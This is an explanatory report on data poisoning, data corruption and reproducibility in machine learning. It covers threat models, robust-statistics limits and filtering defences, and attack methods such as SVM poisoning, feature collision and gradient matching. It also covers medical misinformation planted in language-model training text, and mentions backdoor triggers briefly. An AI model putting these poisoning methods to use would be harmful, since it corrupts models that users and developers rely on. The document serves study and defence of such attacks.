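# Data Poisoning, Data Corruption and Reproducibility in Machine Learning

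## How data shape a trained system and what can go wrong with them

In machine learning, engineers build a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model takes on whatever patterns the examples contain, including errors. Data are corrupted when the examples differ, by accident or on purpose, from what they are supposed to record. Data poisoning is deliberate corruption, in which someone alters the training data to change the resulting model. A reported result is reproducible if other people get it when they use the same code and data. Security researchers have mostly studied poisoning, and students of scientific method reproducibility, but both affect how far anyone can rely on a trained model.

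### From examples to a working model

A hypothetical mail provider wants to build a spam filter. Its engineers collect 10,000 past messages, each of which a user has labeled "spam" or "wanted" by clicking a button. They remove duplicates and unreadable files, then split the remaining messages at random. Most go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set, which the engineers don't use to fit the model. Many teams also keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model.

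The simplest useful filter gives every word a numerical weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant, to get a score s. It then converts the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and blocks the message if p is above one half. The weights are the model's parameters, and before training they are close to arbitrary.

Fitting the weights requires a measure of error, called the loss. Let p be the filter's estimate of the probability that a message is spam, and let y = 1 if the message is labelled spam and y = 0 if it is labelled wanted. The usual loss for one message is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. It is near zero when the filter is confidently right and grows without limit when it is confidently wrong. Training lowers the average loss over the training set in small steps. After each message, the weight of every word in it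 changes by η(y − p), where η is a small number that sets the step size. If the message is labelled spam and p is too low, the weights of its words go up.

Larger systems work on the same principle with far more parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning as passing data through layers of connected nodes and using an algorithm to adjust the strengths of the connections, or weights, when the model makes mistakes. It does this without anyone choosing what a given weight should stand for.

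Chance also affects the trained system. In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) name the starting weights, the shuffling of the data and the order of the batches (the small groups of examples used for each adjustment) as random elements of training. In the spam example, the division into training and test sets is random too. A random seed is a number that fixes such choices, because a program that starts from the same seed draws the same sequence of supposedly random numbers.

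After fitting the filter, the engineers test it by running it on the held-out messages and counting how many it sorts correctly. They hold these messages back because a model can do well on its training set by memorising it, which would not help it sort new mail. Once deployed, the filter sorts new messages that have no labels. Many providers keep collecting users' clicks at this stage and retrain the filter on them.

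A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, goes through a longer version of this process. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because that token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers, to adapt it to a task or a style of response. Corruption can enter at both stages. The pretraining text is too large for people to read through. A fine-tuning set may be small enough to read, but each example makes up a larger share of it.

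### Four failures of one filter

Suppose a user tries to report a message about a lottery prize but presses the wrong button, so the message enters the training set as "wanted". If the filter already gives it a spam probability of 0.88, the correct label would have raised each word's weight by 0.12η. The wrong label lowers it by 0.88η, a change more than seven times as large and in the wrong direction. A few scattered mistakes among 10,000 messages do little harm, since correct examples of the same kind pull the weights back. A faulty import script that swaps every label from March does more harm. The weights then follow the error, because the update is calculated the same way whether or not a label is correct.

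A spammer can get a similar effect on purpose. The spammer opens several hundred accounts with the provider, sends them advertisements for a pill with the made-up name Veltrine, and marks every message as wanted. The provider collects these clicks with all the others. At the next training run the weight of "Veltrine" falls far below zero, and from then on the advertisements reach everybody. These planted messages are poisoned examples, training items that an attacker has added or altered. The test may well miss them, because a random division puts some of them into the test set with their false labels, and letting them through then counts as correct.

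Another spammer changes only the message and leaves the training data alone. Suppose the constant in the score is −1, the word "prize" has a weight of 3, and the other words in the message have weights of zero. The score is 2 and the probability of spam is 0.88, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "agenda", which each have a weight of −1.5 from training on ordinary office mail. The score drops to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the message goes through, although the weights have not changed. The altered message is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong.

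In the last case, other companies can't reproduce a result, though no spammer is involved. The provider's engineers announce that their filter sorts 99% of mail correctly. Two other companies download the code, train the filter and get 96%. Perhaps the engineers tried twenty random divisions of the mail and published the best score. Perhaps copies of the same newsletter were in both the training and the test set. This is a form of leakage, in which a filter scores well by using information it would not have in real use. Or perhaps the published code left out the cleaning script. The filter may still work well, but the 99% does not measure its performance on new mail.

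### Accidents, attacks and threat models

The wrong click and the planted advertisement differ in intent. If a careless user and a spammer submit the same message with the same false label, the filter's weights change by the same amount. But an attacker chooses the messages, words and labels that best serve the purpose, and can change them once a defence appears. Accidental errors are not chosen for their effect, although some, like the swapped labels of March, follow a pattern. A filter's record with accidental errors is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform against the same number of planted messages.

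*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, leaves out design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they take place. Poisoning attacks happen during training. In data poisoning the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples, and in model poisoning the adversary tampers directly with the model and its parameters. Evasion attacks happen after deployment and use modified inputs, such as the message about the meeting. The stage also affects the remedy. A poisoning attack damages the filter, so the provider must repair it or retrain it on better data. An adversarial example leaves the filter unchanged, and the provider has to deal with a weakness that was already there. Backdoors involve both stages, because poisoned training data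 make the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present in its input.

Any claim about security also needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three aims. An attacker may try to make a system unusable for others (an availability breakdown), make it produce outputs the attacker prefers (an integrity violation), or extract private information from it. The Veltrine spammer has the second aim. A competitor who wanted the filter to block so much good mail that customers left would have the first.

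Their list of capabilities is longer. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use or the source code of the learning program, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The list also includes a restriction, since in some attacks the adversary can insert examples but cannot control their labels. The spammer would be in that position if the provider's own staff did all the labelling, and the Veltrine scheme would fail because it depends on false labels.

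Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and can at most query it. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real spammers have white-box knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues concede that it is a very strong assumption. Researchers make it anyway to test a system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defence is in place.

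Without these details, a claim such as "our filter resists poisoning" has no definite meaning. The filter might stop a spammer who has ten accounts and cannot set labels, but fail against one who has a thousand accounts and can set them. The most important number in the threat model is often the contamination fraction ε, which is the share of the training data that is corrupt.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

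Checks on a result like the disputed 99% differ in who does them and with what. From here on, this report uses three terms for them. Repeatability means the same team gets the same result again with the same code, data and machines. Reproducibility means another team gets the same result from the original code and data. Replicability means a new study with new data reaches the same conclusion. The provider's engineers test repeatability when they rerun their own training program. The second company would test reproducibility if it ran that program on the provider's 10,000 messages. A university would test replicability if it trained a similar filter on its own mail to see whether such filters beat the older method of listing forbidden words.

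"The same result" can mean identical weights, the same accuracy to the last decimal, or an accuracy close enough to support the same claim. The Association for Computing Machinery's rules for certifying published work, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), call for results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and for any differences to leave the main claims standing. Afzaal and colleagues describe a common practice in deep learning of training several times and comparing the whole spread of results.

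The literature uses the three words inconsistently, and sometimes in opposite senses. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces the confusion to two traditions. In analytical chemistry, reproducibility has long meant the agreement between measurements made by different people in different laboratories with different equipment. In 1992 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of checkable computation, used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data. The ACM followed the laboratory usage in 2016 and called Claerbout's reproducibility "replicability". In 2020 it swapped the two definitions to match usage outside computing, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), but did not update documents that already carried badges. A "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper therefore means roughly the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge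 today.

The exchange did not settle the matter. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions of these and related terms that found no agreed definition. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) still reports inconsistent use of the terms across research communities.

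Terminology is most awkward when a team writes its own code but works on the original data. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, call this replicability, while Desai and colleagues call it independent reproducibility. It is neither under the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which require the same code for reproducibility and new data for replicability. The term used here is reimplementation. Reimplementation can expose a programming error, but it provides little evidence about whether the data were sound.

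Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, avoid the dispute over terms by distinguishing three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means that a study gives enough detail about its procedures and data for others to repeat them exactly. Results reproducibility means that an independent study with closely matched procedures obtains the same results. Inferential reproducibility means that a new study, or a reanalysis of the old one, leads to the same conclusions.

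### What has to hold for a claim to be trusted

Goodman and colleagues also warn that treating such terms as a stand-in for truth leads to misunderstandings. Suppose the spam filter's provider publishes its code, seed, software versions and all 10,000 messages, including the Veltrine advertisements. Another company runs the program and obtains the same weights and the same accuracy to the last digit. It has reproduced the result, but its filter is poisoned too. Desai and colleagues make a related point about what they call external repeatability. If outsiders rerun an experiment without examining whether it was correct, their run adds little to the trust earned by the original team's own repetition. The National Academies' committee uses the image of an archery target, on which arrows can cluster tightly far from the bull's-eye. When the correct result is unknown, closer agreement between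 runs is therefore not evidence of greater accuracy.

New data are a better check, but only if whatever corrupted the original data did not also affect them. A university that trained a spam filter on its own mail would probably find that Veltrine advertisements look like spam, unless the spammer had also opened accounts there.

The provider might retrain its filter with a different seed on what should be the same messages, and find that a few messages it used to block now get through. This could be ordinary variation between runs, or somebody could have altered the data between them. The changed verdicts alone may not be enough to tell which.

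Four conditions must hold before anyone should trust the claim that this filter sorts 99% of mail correctly. The messages and labels must record what they are supposed to record. Anyone with a motive to alter them must have lacked the means, or the alterations must have been too few to matter, and judging this requires a threat model. The test mail must resemble the mail that the filter will receive in use, including mail from hostile senders. The accuracy figure must hold up when the random seed changes and when a different team repeats the work. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and the published accuracy would look the same.

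## How much corrupted data a learner can withstand

The mean is about the simplest thing a program can learn from data, and one bad value can ruin the estimate. If someone raises one of 100 numbers by 10,000, the mean rises by 10,000/100 = 100. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, shifts by at most one place in the ordering.

Statisticians compare methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/n for the mean of n values, which approaches zero as n grows, and one half for the median. No reasonable method of locating the centre of the data does better than the median, because once more than half of the values are corrupt, they can be mistaken for the uncorrupted ones.

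The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted data at which an estimate becomes worthless, but it does not measure how wrong the estimate can be below that fraction. To study that error, statisticians use a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each value comes from the distribution of interest, P, with probability 1−ε and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution, Q, and the analyst cannot see which. The data therefore follow the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where ε is the contamination fraction.

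Suppose P is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 10%. An adversary moves the median most by putting all of Q far out on one side, say the right. Half of all the data lies below the median m, and that half comes entirely from P. So 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of P below m, and m is about 0.14. The median moves by up to 0.43 with 25% contamination and by up to 0.97 with 40%.

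Collecting more data does not remove this error. If two bell curves have centres 0.28 apart, an adversary who contaminates 10% of the data can choose a different Q for each so that the two mixtures are identical. Any estimate is then at least 0.14 away from one of the centres, so no method can do better than the median. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this argument to show that the error of every method is at least proportional to ε, however large the sample.

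Huber's adversary can only add values, without seeing the rest of the sample. Diakonikolas and Kane mostly work with a stronger adversary, who can inspect the whole sample, delete up to a fraction ε of it and replace the deleted values with any others. This adversary can move the lowest tenth of the values to the far right, which shifts the median by 0.25. The stronger model is closer to an attacker who can edit a dataset, while Huber's suits one who can only contribute to it.

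### The limit for classifiers

A similar limit applies to classifiers, such as spam filters. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability ε, an adversary who knows the correct rule replaces the example and its label with anything they choose. Kearns and Li proved that, for a permitted error rate e, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e on clean data unless ε is less than e/(1+e). For example, a learner can guarantee an error rate below 10% only if the adversary controls less than 0.1/1.1 of the examples, or about 9.1%.

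The limit holds for almost any set of candidate rules, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short proof that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of a provider's mail is office notices and 10% is Veltrine advertisements. Both candidate rules let the notices through, but only one blocks the advertisements. A filter that follows the wrong rule has an error of 10%, so the learner has to find out which rule is right.

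The adversary submits an advertisement with the wrong label at every opportunity. If ε is 1/11, about 1,000 of every 11,000 messages come from the adversary. The other 10,000 include 9,000 notices and 1,000 correctly labelled advertisements. The learner therefore receives 1,000 advertisements marked "spam" and 1,000 marked "wanted", and would receive the same if the other rule were true. A larger sample has the same proportions, so it doesn't break the tie. An adversary with more opportunities can produce the same tie by passing some examples on unaltered.

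Random mistakes are much easier to withstand. If each label flips with probability ε regardless of what the message contains, a filter with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of ε + R(1−2ε). With 40% of labels flipped, a perfect filter disagrees with 40% of them, and a filter with 10% error disagrees with 42%. The better filter still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data a learner can identify it at any flip rate below one half. The number of examples enough to guarantee this grows as 1/(1−2ε)², which at 40% is 25 times the number for clean labels.

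A learner can also come close to Kearns and Li's limit, at least in principle. They showed that when ε is below e/4, a learner succeeds by taking a large sample and choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, as ε approaches the limit, the number of examples required rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them.

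Computing time is a further obstacle, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may mean trying every candidate. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), describes a general method for making fast learners tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner would need if the data were clean. For s = 10,000, that is roughly 0.1%. Filters that add up weights, like the one for spam, can withstand more if the clean data follow certain well-behaved distributions. The limit of e/(1+e) applies to learners that must work on any distribution, including the difficult one used in the proof.

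### Why high dimension is harder

To train a large model, a program computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. It then averages the gradients over a batch. An average that withstands corruption would therefore help protect training, but the median does not extend well to lists this long.

The obvious way to extend the median to several dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately. With 10% contamination, each coordinate's median can be off by 0.14, and the same corrupted points can shift all of the medians at once. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so in d dimensions the total error can reach 0.14√d, which is 1.4 for d = 100 and 14 for d = 10,000. Diakonikolas and Kane report the same growth with √d for the geometric median, the point with the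 smallest total distance to the data.

Discarding points far from the mean does not solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point from the standard normal distribution typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because small deviations in so many coordinates add up. An attacker can place 10% of the data at that distance, all in one direction. A filter based on distance cannot tell these points from clean ones, but together they move the mean by about 10.

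The Tukey median, which has existed for decades, combines one-dimensional medians along every possible direction. For normally distributed data, its error stays proportional to ε in any number of dimensions. But it is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can compute it in a reasonable time when d is large.

### Filtering

Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors published a fast alternative in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It only has to find the corrupted points that together move the mean. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by a distance m in some direction, those points must lie on average about m/ε from the true mean in that direction. They then add roughly ε × (m/ε)² = m²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance along the attacker's direction rises from 1 to about 900.

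For data that should follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove any point that lies so far from the rest that it cannot plausibly be clean.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
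4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a bell curve allows.
5. Delete the points beyond the cutoff and return to step 2.

Step 5 also deletes some clean points. Under the algorithm's assumptions, they make up less than a third of the points deleted in each round, so every round leaves the data closer to the original clean sample. Corrupted points that lie in random directions may remain at the end, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

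Step 3 is safe because corruption that shifts the mean would also add variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the largest variance is 1 + λ, the error is at most a constant times (δ + √(ελ)). Here δ measures how far deleting a share ε of the clean points can move their mean.

These guarantees hold only if the clean points are independent draws from one distribution, the analyst knows its variance in each direction or at least an upper limit on it, and the contamination fraction is small. For data with tails like a bell curve's, the sample must also contain on the order of d/ε² points.

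The accuracy also depends on the tails of the clean distribution, or how often it produces extreme values. If the tails are as thin as a bell curve's, the error is about ε√log(1/ε). If the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is about σ√ε. For ε = 1% and σ = 1, these errors are about 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring constants. No method can avoid this loss, because an adversary can delete or imitate genuine extreme values.

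*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation of the first version of the algorithm was so cautious that it removed no outliers in many realistic cases. A revised version handled hundreds of dimensions. On corrupted genetic data, it recovered a known pattern in which people's genes roughly trace a map of Europe. Hundreds of dimensions is still far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model.

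### Is a large model impossible to secure?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. Its central theorem is about averages. Suppose that N users each submit a vector no farther than Δ from zero, and that f of the users are malicious. Then no method can guarantee an estimate of the honest users' mean with an error below fΔ/(N−f).

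The proof resembles Kearns and Li's. Suppose N−f users report −Δ along some direction and the other f report +Δ. If those f users are malicious, the honest mean is −Δ. If they are honest and f users in the majority are malicious instead, the honest mean is higher by 2fΔ/(N−f). The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate misses one of the two means by at least half that gap. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with one malicious user in every thousand and a model with d = 10¹² parameters. Taking Δ to be √d, or one million, they find that the squared error is at least 10⁶, a distance of about 1,000.

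El-Mhamdi and colleagues need three premises to apply the theorem to real models. The first is that the data come from unverified sources, so f is not zero. They estimate that a billion people typing 300 words a day produce a hundred times more text in a decade than all books contain. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's PaLM model, and Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Developers could stop using unverified sources, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose certifying data providers, ideally by giving every person one verifiable digital identity. But they expect a model restricted to trusted data to be much less accurate, and they point out that authentic users spread misinformation too.

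The second premise is that users are heterogeneous, which makes Δ large. People complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, so a planted answer can be hard to distinguish from sincere ones. The whole argument depends on this premise, since El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that an honest majority is sufficient for secure learning when all honest users draw from the same distribution and each supplies enough data. How much users differ depends on the subject, as they disagree about tennis players and vaccines but hardly at all about spelling or arithmetic. A language model also doesn't have to merge rival answers into one, because it can give each a probability and use the context to choose between them. The danger is therefore greatest where sincere opinion is divided or where few people write about a subject.

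The third premise is high dimension. El-Mhamdi and colleagues hold that the best accuracy comes from models large enough to memorise their training data, and that Δ grows with √d. But their proof uses only one direction, so it would work just as well in one dimension. Points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 10¹² dimensions also lie about a million from the centre, but their standard deviation in each direction is only 1. With ε = 0.001, filtering could in theory hold the error for such data near √0.001, or about 0.03, instead of 1,000. The theorem's bad case requires honest users to differ very widely along a single direction. However, a guarantee of this kind for filtering needs on the order of d/ε points, which here is 10¹⁵, far more than there are people.

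The theorem also concerns averaging rather than training. Some learning problems consist only of mean estimation, so a method that could solve every learning problem securely would have to solve mean estimation too. This does not show that predicting text is one of the hard cases. The theorem allows malicious users to submit any list they like, whereas a poisoner can only submit data. Earlier work showed that the two attacks are about equally harmful, but it relied on assumptions such as convexity (roughly, a loss shaped like a single bowl) that neural networks do not meet. Some guarantees are possible for narrower targets. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies an agent's choice of tool when 0.5% of the data are poisoned.

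The theorem is sound. It rules out a general guarantee for models trained on contested material from anonymous sources, but it does not show that every accurate large model is unsafe. Showing that would require evidence of how much real users' gradients differ and how much a given error in the parameters changes the model's behavior.

### How damage grows with the poisoned share

Worst-case limits do not predict what a given amount of poison will do to a real language model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this directly in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* by training models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations. The replies in these conversations were gibberish in some runs and French translations of English documents in others. For each poisoned model, they also trained a clean one with the same design, schedule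 and amount of text.

They then compared the two models on clean text using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss and rises as a model's predictions get worse. The damage Δ is now the relative increase in perplexity, so Δ = 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher than the clean one's.

A standard argument predicts that Δ grows as ε². Training on clean data takes the parameters to a minimum of the loss, and a little poison shifts this minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the loss increases with the square of the distance, so Δ is proportional to ε². In one dimension, if the loss has curvature h and the poison pulls with a slope g, the parameter moves by about εg/h and the loss rises by about ε²g²/(2h). Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any model whose loss is smooth enough to write as a power series and curves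 upwards in every direction from the minimum.

Their training runs did not follow this rule. Instead, the damage fitted a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent a that changed with model size and training length. The exponent determines how much cleaning the data reduces the harm. Removing 90% of the poisoned data cuts the damage 100-fold if a = 2, about 32-fold if a = 1.5 and only 10-fold if a = 1.

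Their explanation starts from heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme values needs a cutoff τ. If τ is low, the learner loses genuine information, adding an error of about τ^(−β). If τ is high, poisoned data gets through, adding an error of about ετ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the attack. The two errors balance when τ is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage grows as ε^a with a = 2β/(β+γ). If β = 3 and γ = 1, for example, a is 1.5. As the tails become thinner, β grows and a returns toward 2.

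Halder and colleagues prove this law too and solve one case exactly, a linear regression on data in which the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q). With plenty of data for each parameter, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. When the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as ε shrinks, it is q/(q+2). For q = 2 the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage 100-fold in the first setting but only 10-fold in the second. This is because a single poisoned example can dominate when there are few examples per parameter, whereas plentiful clean examples dilute it. Simulations of the regression matched both exponents.

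The link between this regression and language models is a modelling hypothesis. No one sets a cutoff τ in pretraining, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as one. A model quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply, and barely learns the nearly flat ones before training stops. If there are enough nearly flat directions, their distribution has a heavy tail and the same law follows. They found signs of such a tail in one model with 168 million parameters. They must also assume that their training runs lasted about as long as the theory requires for the fractional power to appear.

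A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. Pretraining usually stops before the model reaches a minimum of the loss, and where the loss still slopes, the damage grows in proportion to ε. For any fixed length of training, Halder and colleagues' formula is a sum of terms in ε and ε², which can look like a single fractional power of ε over a limited range. Runs with much smaller values of ε, which they list as future work, would help distinguish the explanations.

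Their measurements also cover only average performance on clean text, not targeted attacks. Some of these attacks appear to need a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples, no matter how large the training set is.

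## Poisoning that lowers accuracy or shifts a model's answers

Raising a model's perplexity on clean text damages it broadly, and many attackers want something narrower. Attacks that need no trigger, and so don't require changing the model's inputs once it is in use, have three main aims. The first is to lower accuracy overall. A competitor who wants customers to leave an email provider may want its filter to make more mistakes of every kind. The second is to change the model's answer on a specific input. A fraudster may want the filter to let a single email through but otherwise work as usual. The third is to shift many answers a little. A drug company might want a chatbot to recommend its product slightly more often.

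### A problem inside a problem

Researchers describe all three aims with the same two-level optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the poison, and the learner then trains on everything it receives:

- Outer level: choose P from C so that A(θ*(P)) is as small as possible.
- Inner level: θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, z) over all examples z in D and P.

Here D is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned examples. θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss on one example, so the inner level is ordinary training and θ*(P) is the resulting model. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attacker gets what they want. C contains every poison the attacker can use. It expresses part of the threat model mathematically, for example by limiting the number of poisoned examples, fixing their labels or capping the change to each pixel of an image.

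Only A depends on the attacker's aim. For the competitor, it is minus the model's average loss on fresh, clean mail. For the fraudster, it is −log(1 − p), where p is the spam probability that the filter gives to the letter. For the drug company, it is the average of −log q over many questions, where q is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer.

If the inner level has a simple formula, as it does when the learner only estimates a mean, the attacker can solve the problem with algebra. Neural networks have no such formula, so to find the best change to a single pixel, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every step of a training run. That takes too much computation for a large network, so researchers have spent much of their work on poisoning looking for shortcuts.

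### From spam filters to neural networks

The first experiments did not use this mathematics. In 2004 several researchers tested what happens when spammers pad their messages with innocent words. Most tried to get past an already trained filter, but Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University also put padded spam into the training data. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam then fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had learned to treat common English words as signs of spam, so it blocked more good mail.

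Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tackled the two-level problem directly. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its boundary moves smoothly when one training point moves a little, so an attacker can calculate which direction to move a poisoned point to increase the classifier's error the most. Biggio and colleagues copied an example from one class, gave it the other class's label and moved it a small step in that direction. They refitted the classifier and repeated the calculation and the step until the error on a validation set stopped rising.

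Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 images for training. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a random label flip did. In one run, the poisoned image started as a 7 labelled "1", and its lower stroke gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. Results varied widely between samples of digits, partly because the samples were small. The researchers let the attacker see all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, although a real attacker could use similar data instead.

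A person who checks labels might notice a 7 marked as a 1, so later attackers used correctly labelled, or clean-label, poison. In feature collision, a method from 2018, the attacker picks a target image, such as a photograph of an otter, and wants the network to classify it as a dog. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer assigns a class from these features. The attacker alters a picture of a dog until its features nearly match the otter's, while trying to keep it looking like a dog. If the victim then retrains the last layer on this picture, the network learns to classify that region of feature space, which includes the otter, as "dog". The method works poorly on a network trained from scratch, because the features change during training.

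Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a shortcut for that harder case, called gradient matching. An attacker with no restrictions would insert the otter photograph with the label "dog", and training would then push the parameters along its gradient, g_t. Geiping and colleagues instead alter real pictures of dogs so that their average gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction. They measure the mismatch as 1 − (g_t · g_p)/(|g_t||g_p|), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles, and adjust the pixels to reduce it.

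This works because a training step of size η along −g_p changes the attacker's loss by about −η(g_t · g_p). As long as the two gradients point roughly the same way and the steps are small, every step that trains the network to recognise dogs also moves it towards misclassifying the otter. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this. However, they match the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, taken from a network they have already trained. The victim's training passes through many other settings, and only experiments can show whether the gradients stay matched there.

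In the experiments, changing 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, often made a network trained from scratch on it misclassify the target. No pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Making the poison took about as much computation as one pass through the training data. An earlier method, which simulated several steps of the victim's training, needed the equivalent of 8,893 passes on a smaller collection.

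### Success rates under a common test

High success rates in this literature often depended on the conditions of the test. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original experiments for several attacks and changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials under its original conditions. A successor called convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded in 88%. When the victim used data augmentation, the routine practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of images, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network design that the attacker had not used to make the poison. Mirroring the target photograph reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

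The original experiments had other weaknesses. They used only 30 and 50 trials, mostly with the same pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran all the attacks under the same rules, with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the three standard tests, about 1% of the training images were poisoned.

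| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |

The ranking also depends on the dataset. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32% when the networks were trained from scratch. Some targeted attacks are therefore a danger to networks trained in the ordinary way, but a success rate from one experimental setup is a poor guide to the risk in others.

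### False medical facts

An attacker needs no optimisation to poison a language model with false claims, since they can just write the claims themselves. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested such poisoning in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by inserting AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and training language models on the result. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, concludes that even a small amount of such text can produce models that endanger patients.

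The team generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In the smallest attack, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, and that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack had not targeted. The 4.8% increase is more informative than the 7% figure because clean models also make medical errors.

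Open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work. This is probably because such benchmarks average over many subjects, so a few wrong answers about vaccines barely change the score. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* similarly reports that, in fine-tuning, harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share of the data grew, while scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

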